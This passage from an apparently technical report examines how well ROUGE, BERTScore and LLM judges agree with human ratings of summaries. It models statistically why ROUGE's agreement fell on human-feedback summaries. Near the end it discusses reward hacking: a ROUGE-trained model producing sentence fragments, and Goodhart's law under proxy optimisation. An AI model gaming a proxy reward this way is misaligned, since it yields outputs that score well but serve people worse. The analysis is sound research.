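Cachola and colleagues report agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The last column of the table below converts alpha to an approximate agreement rate, assuming readers and metrics always picked one of the two summaries. SummaQA tests whether a summary contains the answers to questions about the source. The last two rows are for language models asked to rate overall quality from the reader's point of view.

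| Measure | Alpha | Approximate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.077 | 54% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.117 | 56% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.032 | 52% |
| SummaQA | 0.173 | 59% |
| BERTScore | −0.029 | 49% |
| Prometheus (7B) as judge | −0.036 | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) as judge | −0.103 | 45% |

With 420 comparisons, the margin of error on these percentages is about 5 points either way, or somewhat more because each reader made several choices. ROUGE-2 may therefore have been slightly better than chance, but the results for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L cannot be distinguished from chance.

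In first-round contests between the two models, readers preferred DeepSeek's summary 73% of the time, so their choices were not random. Always picking DeepSeek would have predicted those choices far better than the metrics predicted choices overall.

This test put ROUGE at an unusual disadvantage because no reference summaries existed for the readers' questions, so the researchers used the titles of the ten papers instead. A summary could match the titles by naming the right topics without answering the question. The result shows that titles are an inadequate substitute for a reference summary, but it is weaker evidence of how ROUGE performs when the reference is written for the same reader.

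The way the researchers scored ties may have lowered the results for every metric. When a metric gave two summaries nearly equal scores, they counted its choice as "neither", an answer that readers gave in only about 9% of comparisons. A judge that often gave both summaries the same rating would therefore have a negative alpha even if it never favoured the wrong one.

In a separate experiment, the researchers altered human summaries of scientific papers and checked whether the scores changed as they should. ROUGE-1 fell every time they added an unrelated sentence. This was an easy test for ROUGE, because the unaltered summary served as the reference and any addition lowered precision. The Llama judge's ratings for informativeness tended to rise instead, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85 between the rating and the number of unrelated sentences.

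### Shared words as a sign of accuracy

In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) report the most favourable recent result for word overlap. They studied short "highlights" that a language model had written from hotel descriptions to help travellers choose. They used 120 highlights, each judged by 19 to 22 people who had passed an attention check. For each highlight, they compared the metrics with the share of people who found a hallucination, meaning a statement the description did not support.

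The table gives Spearman correlations, signed so that a positive value means higher scores went with fewer reported hallucinations. Entailment is a small neural model's estimate of the probability that the highlight follows logically from the description.

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.67 |
| Share of the highlight's words found in the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
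| ROUGE-L recall | 0.56 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.38 |

Here the metrics compared each highlight with the hotel description rather than a reference summary. One highlight mentioned views across the Hudson River, but the hotel was in Dubai. "Hudson" does not occur in a description of a Dubai hotel, so counting shared words can catch the error. The test shows that overlap with the source can expose invented facts in short texts, but not that overlap with a reference predicts which summary people prefer. A dull highlight copied from the description would score well.

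Schmidtová and colleagues also concluded that language models were unreliable judges of accuracy. They tested this on different data, in which two crowd workers marked the exact words that were wrong in each of 496 highlights. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Gemma 3 came closest to the workers' mix of error types.

The crowd workers were unreliable too. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and experts at the company found no error in slightly over half of a sample of the marked passages. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed a check that most of the workers failed.

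The researchers wrote that no language model agreed with the workers as closely as the workers agreed with each other. Their figures support this for the longer hotel descriptions but not clearly for the shorter ones. On the shorter ones, the passages marked by the two groups of workers had an overlap score of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o's passages scored 0.27 against the first group's and 0.29 against the second's.

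Word overlap also did not beat the language models on the same data. On the 496 highlights, its correlation with the presence of any error fell to 0.17, and ROUGE-L F1's fell to 0.06. Part of the fall is probably because each highlight had two unreliable judgements instead of about 20 better ones. The study is good evidence for using word overlap as a check on facts that takes little compute, but not for preferring it to an LLM judge.

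### Language models as judges

An LLM judge can read the source and rate a summary without any reference, so it need not penalise paraphrases. An early example is G-Eval, from 2023. According to *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), G-Eval has the model reason step by step and then fill in a form, which brings its scores closer to human preferences. The clearest evidence on whether such judges match people better than ROUGE does comes from studies that tested both on the same summaries.

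Nguyen and colleagues did this with three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models rated each summary separately, and the majority vote became the final rating. The table gives Kendall's tau with the human ratings. The two QAGS news sets each contain summaries from only one model.

| Dataset | Quality | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Accuracy | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
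| SummEval | Coverage | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | Accuracy | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| QAGS, XSum | Accuracy | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Coverage | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Scientific papers | Coverage | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Government reports | Coverage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Patents | Coverage | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

The judges matched human ratings far better than ROUGE did on news, but only slightly better on Reddit posts. On government reports, the judges' scores had no correlation with human ratings of coverage, while ROUGE-L scores had a moderate one. The government-report data cover only 12 systems and 17 documents, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

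Nguyen and colleagues attribute the judges' failure to the length of the reports, which they give as about 27,000 words on average. That figure is probably a count of characters. The same table lists the average SummEval summary at 343 words, but SummEval uses CNN/DailyMail articles, whose summaries are usually about 300 characters long. The reports would then be closer to 4,500 words, and length alone would be a weaker explanation for the failure.

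*UniSumEval* (2024) also found that, across several kinds of document, ROUGE agreed with human scores of single summaries much less than an LLM judge related to G-Eval did. The two were comparable, however, for reports, medical literature and science fiction.

For summaries of computer code, the evidence conflicts. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) reports that conventional metrics clearly outperformed LLM judges, whose correlations with human scores barely reached 0.30 and were sometimes negative. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, describes work on commit messages (programmers' notes explaining a change) in which GPT-4 agreed strongly with people, while ROUGE and BLEU agreed only weakly.

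LLM judges can rank whole systems well. In *CourtPressGER* (2025), an LLM judge scored German press releases that ten model configurations generated from court decisions. Its average scores ordered 41 of the 45 pairs of configurations the same way as the human rankings (Kendall's tau = 0.82).

On single summaries, how well LLM judges agree with people depends on which quality they are rating. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings by Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with those of SummEval's experts on 320 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency, it was −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen.

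The instructions may have caused part of the disagreement on fluency, because they told the judges to look for formatting faults and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. Crowd workers also had a negative alpha with the experts on fluency, so the disagreement is not limited to machine judges.

*Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) likewise found no model that was the best judge of every quality. Models that wrote better summaries tended to be better judges, with a correlation of 0.71, so results from a small judge may understate what a stronger one can do. As with ROUGE, a researcher needs to check any judge against human ratings of the kind of text being evaluated.

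### Do the judges favour machine summaries?

A language model used as a judge might favour text that resembles its own. Fang and colleagues examined this with nine small models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They used 562 articles from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to guides, each with a human summary of 95 to 105 words. Each judge chose between the human summary and a machine summary of about the same length.

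The judges saw each pair of summaries in both orders. The researchers counted a preference if a judge picked the same summary both times and a tie if its choice changed with the order. They then grouped the results by how much the machine summary overlapped with the human one, measured by the average of two ROUGE and two BLEU scores.

The LLM judges rarely chose the human summary, however much wording it shared with the machine summary. All but the smallest model chose the machine summary more often as this overlap fell. ROUGE and the judges therefore disagree most when the two summaries share little wording, because ROUGE scores the machine summary low and the judges tend to prefer it.

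Whether this is a bias depends on which summaries people would have chosen, and Fang and colleagues collected no human ratings. People often prefer machine summaries to CNN/DailyMail highlights, so the judges may sometimes have been right. Part of the pattern also follows from the design, because a judge has less reason to prefer either summary when the two are more alike, and its choice then depends more on the order in which they are shown. To get summaries with high overlap, the researchers also had models rephrase the human summary, so those versions had nearly the same content as the human summary they were compared with.

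Liu and colleagues found that stronger judges could favour human writing. They had the five models that wrote the summaries also judge them, but excluded each model's judgements of its own summaries. The judges ranked the human reference above each model's summary 70% to 95% of the time, compared with 66% to 90% for the crowd workers.

The two studies used different judges and different references, and either difference could explain their opposite results. LLM judges do not necessarily prefer machine text, but small models still might, particularly when nobody has checked their choices against human readers' choices.

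## Statistical explanations for the fall in agreement

ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference in the same way for every summary, so if it agrees with people less often, something else must have changed. People may be choosing less reliably, the summaries may differ less in quality, the study may group the summaries differently, the references may no longer be better than the summaries, or training may have removed the differences that ROUGE can detect. Each of these changes would produce different results, so published figures can partly distinguish between them.

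It helps to work with correlations instead of agreement rates. The conversion is the same as for best-of-N selection, with $r$ now standing for the correlation:

$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

ROUGE agreed with labelers 56.9% of the time on the 6.7B supervised model's summaries and 49.9% of the time on the human-feedback model's, which correspond to correlations of 0.22 and zero.

### Noisier human choices

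Labelers sometimes pick the worse summary because they misread it, hurry or have unusual tastes. Suppose that $\rho$ is ROUGE's correlation with the average judgement of very many labelers, and $R$ is the correlation between the judgements of two individual labelers. If labelers make their errors independently, ROUGE's correlation with a single labeler is

$$r = \rho\sqrt{R}$$

If $\rho$ stays at 0.5 and $R$ falls from 0.64 to 0.36, $r$ falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and agreement falls from 63% to 60%, even though ROUGE is as good as before.

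If this explanation is right, every metric's correlation with individual labelers should shrink by the same factor, and averaging over more labelers should restore the correlation. Agreement between two automatic metrics should not change, because it does not depend on labelers' errors.

The last prediction fails, because Stiennon and colleagues found that their 1.3B and 6.7B reward models gave the higher score to the same summary in 78.8% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model, but only 71.4% of pairs from the human-feedback model. A reward model gives a summary the same score every time, so careless labelers cannot have caused this fall. The human-feedback model's summaries must have been harder to tell apart.

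Noise matters less when researchers compare whole systems. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, treat human ratings as unbiased but highly variable. The average of many ratings approaches the true score, but the average of a few can easily be off. A metric's average varies little from one set of documents to another, but it can be biased.

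Wei and Jia measured both kinds of error on 136 pairs of systems from SummEval. Across 10,000 resamples of the data, ROUGE-4, which matches four-word sequences, disagreed with the experts about which system was better for 29.6% of pairs. Bias accounted for 29.4 percentage points of this, and more articles or ratings would not remove it. The variability of ROUGE's own scores added 0.8 points, and errors in the human ranking lowered the figure by 0.6. An appendix gives ROUGE's error as 22.1%, without explaining the difference.

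Errors in the human ranking can lower a metric's measured error because they sometimes turn a wrong answer into an apparently right one. If the metric is right on a share $p$ of pairs and the human ranking is wrong on a share $n$, regardless of the pair, the measured error is

$$(1-p) + n(2p-1)$$

A metric that guesses at random has $p = 0.5$, so its measured error is 50% however noisy the ratings are. With $p = 0.706$ and $n = 0.045$, roughly the figures for SummEval, the formula predicts that noise raises the measured error by about 2 points. The noise actually lowered it slightly, probably because the experts erred mostly on close pairs, which ROUGE-4 often ordered wrongly too.

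Noisy ratings do little to explain why ROUGE ranks systems poorly on SummEval. They matter more when only one person judges each comparison, as in most of Stiennon and colleagues' data.

### A narrower range of quality

A bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram or two can rank adults by weight quite well, but not a group who all weigh about 70 kg. Its errors are the same size in both cases, but the differences between people are smaller in the second group.

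Statisticians call this range restriction. Let $u$ be the new standard deviation of quality divided by the old one. If the metric responds to quality as before and its errors keep their size, its correlation with quality changes from $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

If the spread of summary quality halves, a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.72, and one of 0.30 falls to 0.16. The same change in the summaries therefore removes a larger share of a weak metric's correlation than of a strong one's.

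The formula predicts lower agreement in any narrow range, whether the summaries are good or bad. Bhandari and colleagues found this pattern when they divided summaries into three score ranges of equal width, though they compared metrics with one another and not with human judgments. They averaged only the statistically significant correlations, which tends to leave out the weakest ones, so the true agreement within each range may be lower than they reported.

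Range restriction can bring a positive correlation close to zero but cannot make it negative. The negative correlations Peyrard found among top-scoring summaries therefore need another explanation, such as the way he selected the summaries.

When researchers compare whole systems, bias in ROUGE is more likely to change the ranking if the systems are close in quality. Suppose ROUGE consistently undervalues one system by the equivalent of 2 points of human rating, perhaps because the system paraphrases more. ROUGE still ranks that system above a rival if people rate it 3 points higher, but not if they rate it only 1 point higher. Scoring more articles doesn't remove the bias and makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

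Systems of similar quality are also hard to distinguish with human ratings. Wei and Jia imagined a perfect annotator who gives every translation its exact average score. They calculated that detecting a difference of 1 point on a 100-point scale would still take at least 10,000 of this annotator's ratings, because some sentences are harder to translate than others. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in a 2019 comparison were less than 3 points apart.

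In translation, metrics can be the better choice for such comparisons. Wei and Jia found that BERTScore ordered pairs of translation systems as accurately as 600 human ratings per system. In summarization, no metric came close to the experts' accuracy, no matter how few expert ratings they used. Their analysis assumes that human ratings are right on average, so any consistent bias among the experts would lower the metrics' measured accuracy.

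### Groups mixed together

A study that combines two different groups of summaries can find a correlation that exists in neither. Suppose the groups are equal in size, and their averages differ by $d_m$ standard deviations on the metric and $d_h$ on the human ratings. If the correlation within each group is $w$, the correlation in the combined data is

$$r_{pooled} = \frac{w + d_m d_h/4}{\sqrt{(1 + d_m^2/4)(1 + d_h^2/4)}}$$

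| Within each group ($w$) | Metric gap ($d_m$) | Human gap ($d_h$) | Combined correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| −0.20 | 2 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | 2 | −2 | −0.40 |

In the last two rows, the combined correlation has the opposite sign to the correlation within the groups, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

The SQuALITY data resemble the first row, with a ROUGE-1 correlation of 0.63 overall and almost none within either group. If a researcher switched from the combined data to the machine summaries alone, ROUGE's agreement would fall sharply even though no model had improved.

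The last row resembles Zhang and colleagues' comparison, in which large ROUGE-L gaps between large language models usually matched human ratings, but supervised models still had higher ROUGE-L scores than the large language models. Adding a new type of model to a study can therefore turn a positive correlation negative, even if ROUGE tracks human ratings as well as before within each type.

Mixing groups cannot explain Stiennon and colleagues' fall from 56.9% to 49.9%, because both summaries in every pair came from the same model.

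### References as a ceiling

Moving closer to a reference improves a summary only while the reference is the better of the two. A simple model shows what happens to agreement once it is not. The model treats quality as a single scale. Let a summary's quality be $q$, the reference's quality $q_{ref}$, and the ROUGE score $-|q - q_{ref}|$ plus random noise. If $q$ is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, and a share $p$ of the model's summaries are better than the reference, the covariance between ROUGE and quality is

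$$\mathrm{Cov} = \sigma^2(1 - 2p)$$

ROUGE then favours the better summaries while fewer than half of them beat the reference, and the worse summaries once more than half do.

Labelers preferred the 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries to the references about 70% of the time, compared with 43% for a 13B supervised model. From these figures, the simple statistical model predicts agreement slightly above 50% for supervised summaries and below 50% for human-feedback ones. The observed agreement of 49.9% has too large a margin of error to test this prediction. The summaries in the compared pairs were also sampled at a higher temperature, which made them worse, so probably fewer than 70% of them beat the references.

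Real summaries can be better than a reference in many ways, such as correcting an error or adding a missing fact, and not all of these improvements reduce overlap with the reference. Closeness to the reference might then be unrelated to quality, and ROUGE's agreement with human preferences would settle near 50% without falling below it.

If this explanation is right, better references should restore agreement. Zhang and colleagues' results support it. When they replaced the original XSum references with summaries by freelance writers, ROUGE-L's correlation with faithfulness changed from negative to positive.

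SQuALITY shows that ROUGE can fail even with good references. Raters scored the human summaries far above the machine ones, so the quality of the references was not the limit, but ROUGE still could not rank the machine summaries. This is probably because competent writers use different words. Two people's answers to the same question about a story shared only 33% of their distinct words and 9% of their word pairs, compared with 20% and 3% for answers about two unrelated stories.

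Using four references instead of one did not help much either. The better BART model's summaries averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 37.9 across the four references and 41.5 against the best-matching one. Wang and colleagues concluded that using the best match barely changed the correlation with human ratings because the scores against different references were so similar.

Bhandari and colleagues found that metrics agreed less with one another when more of the reference's vocabulary was absent from the source. Metrics may therefore give less consistent scores on a dataset whose writers paraphrase freely, even if the writing is good.

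### Optimisation that uses up the differences

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern restated this idea, known as Goodhart's law, as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen.

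In the regressional form, the measure is the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. If the goal has variance $g^2$ and the noise has variance $n^2$, a summary that scores $M$ points above average is on average only

$$M \cdot \frac{g^2}{g^2 + n^2}$$

points better. With equal variances, half the apparent advantage is luck. The chosen summary is still better than average, so this form explains disappointing gains but not a decline.

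In the extremal form, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes at extreme scores. One example is the sentence fragments that Paulus and colleagues' model learned to write. The apparent decline in quality under heavy best-of-N selection may be another.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome of selecting by a measure depends on how often its errors are very large. The paper calculates the correlation between measure and goal among only the highest-scoring items. This is range restriction again, applied to the scores instead of to quality. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero very slowly as the selection becomes stricter. A correlation of 0.24, roughly that between ROUGE and labelers on the 1.3B supervised model, would then fall to about 0.08 among the top 1% of summaries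 by ROUGE score.

If very large errors in the score are common enough, the correlation between score and quality becomes negative among the top-scoring summaries, and pushing the score higher does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with such errors and an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top 49% could be counterproductive. Their result does not apply exactly to ROUGE, because ROUGE scores cannot exceed 1, but a few unreadable summaries with very high scores could have a similar effect.

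*Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this risk in its definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward must correlate with the true reward on the outputs of some starting model, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below that model's level. Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE-only model fits this definition.

#### When training improves what ROUGE measures

None of this directly explains the 49.9%, because Stiennon and colleagues did not train their human-feedback model on ROUGE. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal form, in which someone changes a common cause of the measure and the goal, is a closer match. Their example is two school tests whose results correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, marks on both tests may rise, but they will probably correlate less because pupils now differ less in that skill.

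Coverage could play the same role in summarization. Covering the important facts makes a summary better and also tends to raise its ROUGE score. If, after training, every summary covers those facts well, the remaining differences in quality may be in accuracy, which ROUGE barely detects.

Suppose that quality is coverage plus accuracy, and ROUGE is coverage plus noise with a variance of 4. If the three parts are independent and coverage and accuracy have variances $v_c$ and $v_a$, the correlation between ROUGE and quality is

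$$r = \frac{v_c}{\sqrt{(v_c + v_a)(v_c + 4)}}$$

| Case | Variance of coverage | Variance of accuracy | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Both variances shrink equally | 1 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Only coverage shrinks | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 53% |

The total variance in quality is 1.25 in both of the last two cases, so the pairs are equally close in quality. ROUGE does much worse in the last case because the variation it could detect has almost disappeared. For a metric that measured accuracy with the same amount of noise, agreement would rise from 56% before training to 63%.

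Some of Stiennon and colleagues' ratings fit this account. Their human-feedback models scored higher than the supervised ones on every quality, particularly coverage, and coverage correlated strongly with the overall rating across models. But a higher average coverage score does not prove that coverage varied less. Rating several samples per post from each model would test that directly.

Length may have been another common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are longer because they are more informative. Choosing answers for length alone would then produce longer answers that are no better.

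ROUGE, unlike the labelers, showed no preference for longer summaries among those of the human-feedback model. If the researchers used the F1 version of ROUGE, the arithmetic suggests why. With $O$ matching words, a summary of $k$ words and a reference of $m$ words,

$$F1 = \frac{2O}{k + m}$$

Adding a word to a summary raises its F1 on average only if the word's chance of matching the reference is more than half the current F1. The human-feedback model wrote longer summaries, which may already have contained most of the words likely to match, so more words would have been less likely to raise F1. This could explain only a small part of the fall in agreement, because the tendency of longer summaries both to score higher on ROUGE and to be preferred by people had added about 1.4 points.

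### How much of the fall do harder pairs explain?

Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates can be used to estimate how much of the fall in ROUGE's agreement with labelers came from summaries being closer in quality. The calculation below is this report's own. It assumes that all scores and judgements follow normal distributions, that the errors of labelers and ROUGE are independent and do not change in size between the two models, and that there are no ties.

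1. **How much closer were the summaries?** Labelers agreed with each other on 70.8% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model and 60.4% of pairs from the human-feedback model. These rates correspond to values of $R$ of 0.61 and 0.32. If labelers' errors stayed the same size, the spread of quality must have shrunk to about 0.55 of its earlier value, so $u = 0.55$.

2. **How good was ROUGE before?** Its 56.9% agreement with single labelers is a correlation of 0.215. Dividing by $\sqrt{0.61}$ removes the effect of labelers' errors and gives a correlation of 0.276 with their average judgement. Even with perfectly reliable labels, ROUGE would have agreed with people on only about 59% of the supervised model's pairs.

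3. **What would less reliable choices do?** If ROUGE's correlation with the average judgement stayed at 0.276, multiplying it by $\sqrt{0.32}$ would give 0.156, or 55.0% agreement.

4. **What would the narrower range add?** With $u = 0.55$, the range restriction formula lowers 0.276 to 0.157. Multiplying by $\sqrt{0.32}$ then gives 0.089, or 52.8% agreement.

Harder pairs would therefore account for 4.1 points of the 7.0-point fall in ROUGE's agreement with human preferences. The remaining 2.9 points are 1.4 times the 2.1-point standard error of the observed rate, 49.9%.

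The same calculation works for the other measures that Stiennon and colleagues tested. The observed rates include one standard error.

| Measure | Supervised model | Predicted for human-feedback model | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 59.6% | 62.3 ± 2.1% |
| 1.3B reward model | 67.5% | 58.1% | 57.4 ± 2.0% |
| Length | 56.9% | 52.8% | 55.8 ± 2.2% |
| Copying | 56.4% | 52.6% | 52.7 ± 2.1% |
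| ROUGE | 56.9% | 52.8% | 49.9 ± 2.1% |
| Log probability (6.7B supervised) | 54.3% | 51.7% | 47.3 ± 2.2% |

The predictions are close for copying and the smaller reward model. ROUGE and log probability fell furthest below their predictions, and both depend on resemblance to references. A reference ceiling would produce this pattern, but neither gap is large compared with its margin of error. Log probability also favours short summaries, which labelers tended to dislike.

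The 6.7B reward model can help check whether optimisation removed the differences between summaries that a score can detect. Its agreement with labelers fell less than harder pairs alone would predict, though the gap was again little more than one standard error. Agreement might have been expected to fall more than predicted, because training had pushed the human-feedback model towards high scores on this reward model.

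#### How uncertain the estimate is

The least certain figure in the calculation is the 60.4% agreement between labelers, which has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. The next table shows how ROUGE's predicted agreement changes when this figure is one standard error higher or lower.

| Labeler agreement | Predicted ROUGE agreement | Points of the fall explained |
|---|---|---|
| 54.5% | 51.1% | 5.8 of 7.0 |
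| 60.4% | 52.8% | 4.1 of 7.0 |
| 66.3% | 54.9% | 2.0 of 7.0 |

At the upper figure, ROUGE's observed agreement would be 5.0 points below the prediction, which would be hard to attribute to chance. Two standard errors above 60.4% is 72.2%, which is higher than labelers' agreement on the supervised model's summaries, so the labeler data alone cannot rule out that the pairs were no harder.

The reward models provide a second estimate of $u$. Their agreement with each other fell from 78.8% to 71.4%, which implies that $u$ is about 0.67 if what they have in common represents quality. The prediction for ROUGE is then 53.9%, which accounts for 3.0 of the 7.0 points. This estimate does not depend on the small sample of repeated labels, but the reward models learned from the same human choices and probably share some errors.

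The prediction also depends on the assumption that ROUGE's errors stayed the same size. If the human-feedback model's summaries were more alike in wording as well as quality, ROUGE's errors may have shrunk too. If the errors shrank in proportion to the differences in quality, the range restriction in step 4 would disappear and the prediction would return to 55.0%.

On the central estimate, harder summary pairs could account for over half of the fall in ROUGE's agreement with human preferences, and the rest is within sampling error. The remainder could also come from summaries that are better than their references, or from summaries that no longer differ much in coverage, but neither is needed to explain these data.
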